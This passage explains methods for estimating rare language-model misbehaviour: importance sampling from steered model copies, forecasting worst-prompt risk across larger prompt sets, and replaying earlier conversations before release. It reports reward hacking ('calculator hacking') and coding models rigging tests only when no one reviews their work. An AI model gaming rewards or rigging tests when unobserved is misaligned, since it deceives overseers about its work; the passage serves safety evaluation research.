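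### Estimating rare misbehavior

Misbehavior can be rare because a given prompt seldom produces it, or because few prompts produce it at all. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured the chance of a harmful answer to each of 313 harmful requests. With one answer per request, generated by taking the most likely token at each step, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. With 10,000 sampled answers per request, it answered 74.0% of them harmfully at least once.

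Drawing 10,000 answers per prompt takes a lot of compute, so they also sampled from an altered copy of the model. They changed the copy's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, then weighted each harmful answer by its importance ratio, which here is the original model's probability of giving that answer divided by the copy's. The estimated rate of harmful answers is the sum of these weights divided by the number of samples. Suppose the original model answers harmfully once in 10,000 tries and the copy does so 20% of the time. In 500 samples, the copy gives about 100 harmful answers with an average weight of 0.0005, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0005 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. Ordinary sampling would have a 5% chance of finding any harmful answers in 500 samples. In experiments, the method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

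The result applies only to the exact prompt, however. Innocent rewording could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) predict how likely the worst prompt is to produce a behavior in a set much larger than the one they test. They estimate the behavior's probability p for each test prompt and extrapolate from the highest values. In many cases, −log p for the worst prompt shrinks by a roughly constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts produces the behavior once in a million tries, and the worst of 1,000 does so once in 10,000. If the pattern holds, the probability would be about 0.2% for the worst of 10,000 prompts and 1.7% for the worst of 100,000. A developer could therefore predict a noticeable failure rate before observing any failures.

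In one set of tests on dangerous chemical and biological information, the researchers used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. They are useful for deciding where to look, but too imprecise to certify that a model is safe.

Forecasts like these need test prompts that resemble real use. OpenAI gets them by replaying real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next response. When the frequency of a type of misbehavior changed by at least half, this method correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for tests built from prompts that had caused trouble before.

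The method also made a large error for GPT-5.4. It predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking, a form of reward hacking, per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2. The researchers attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as how tools behaved. Better simulation could fix those errors, but very rare events would still be difficult to measure. By the rule of three, ruling out a rate above 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 responses without a case, and the grader must not miss any. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) therefore combines a search for severe failures with an estimate of how often they would occur in a chosen set of prompts.

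The choice of prompts limits all of these estimates. Jones and colleagues assume that test prompts and real prompts come from the same source, and they do not study what happens when users start doing something new. Replayed conversations have the same limitation, because they come from people using an earlier model. If an engineer reviewed every change the earlier coding model made, developers could replay a billion of its sessions and still measure a test-rigging rate of zero. To detect test-rigging that occurs only without review, they would need sessions in which nobody was going to check the work.
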